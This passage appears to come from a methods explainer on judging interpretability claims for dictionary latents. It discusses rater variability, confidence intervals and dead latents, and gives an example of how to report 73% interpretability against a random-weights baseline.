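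Whether the ratings refute "more than 80%" depends on whose standard the claim refers to. Suppose the four raters passed 66, 70, 75 and 81 of the 100 latents each rated. Chance alone would produce a spread at least this wide about 9% of the time, so the raters may or may not have different standards. If the auditor treats them as a sample of all qualified raters, the 95% interval widens to 63% to 83% and no longer excludes a rate just above 80%. The wider interval still supports the claim that most live latents are interpretable, and the same claim about the whole dictionary, for which the lower end falls to about 54%.

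A developer could publish the result like this: "Four blinded raters judged 400 randomly drawn latents and found 73% interpretable (95% interval for these raters, 68% to 77%). We drew the sample from the 56,000 latents, out of 65,536, that were active on our test corpus. The same raters judged 25% of latents from a model with random weights to be interpretable."
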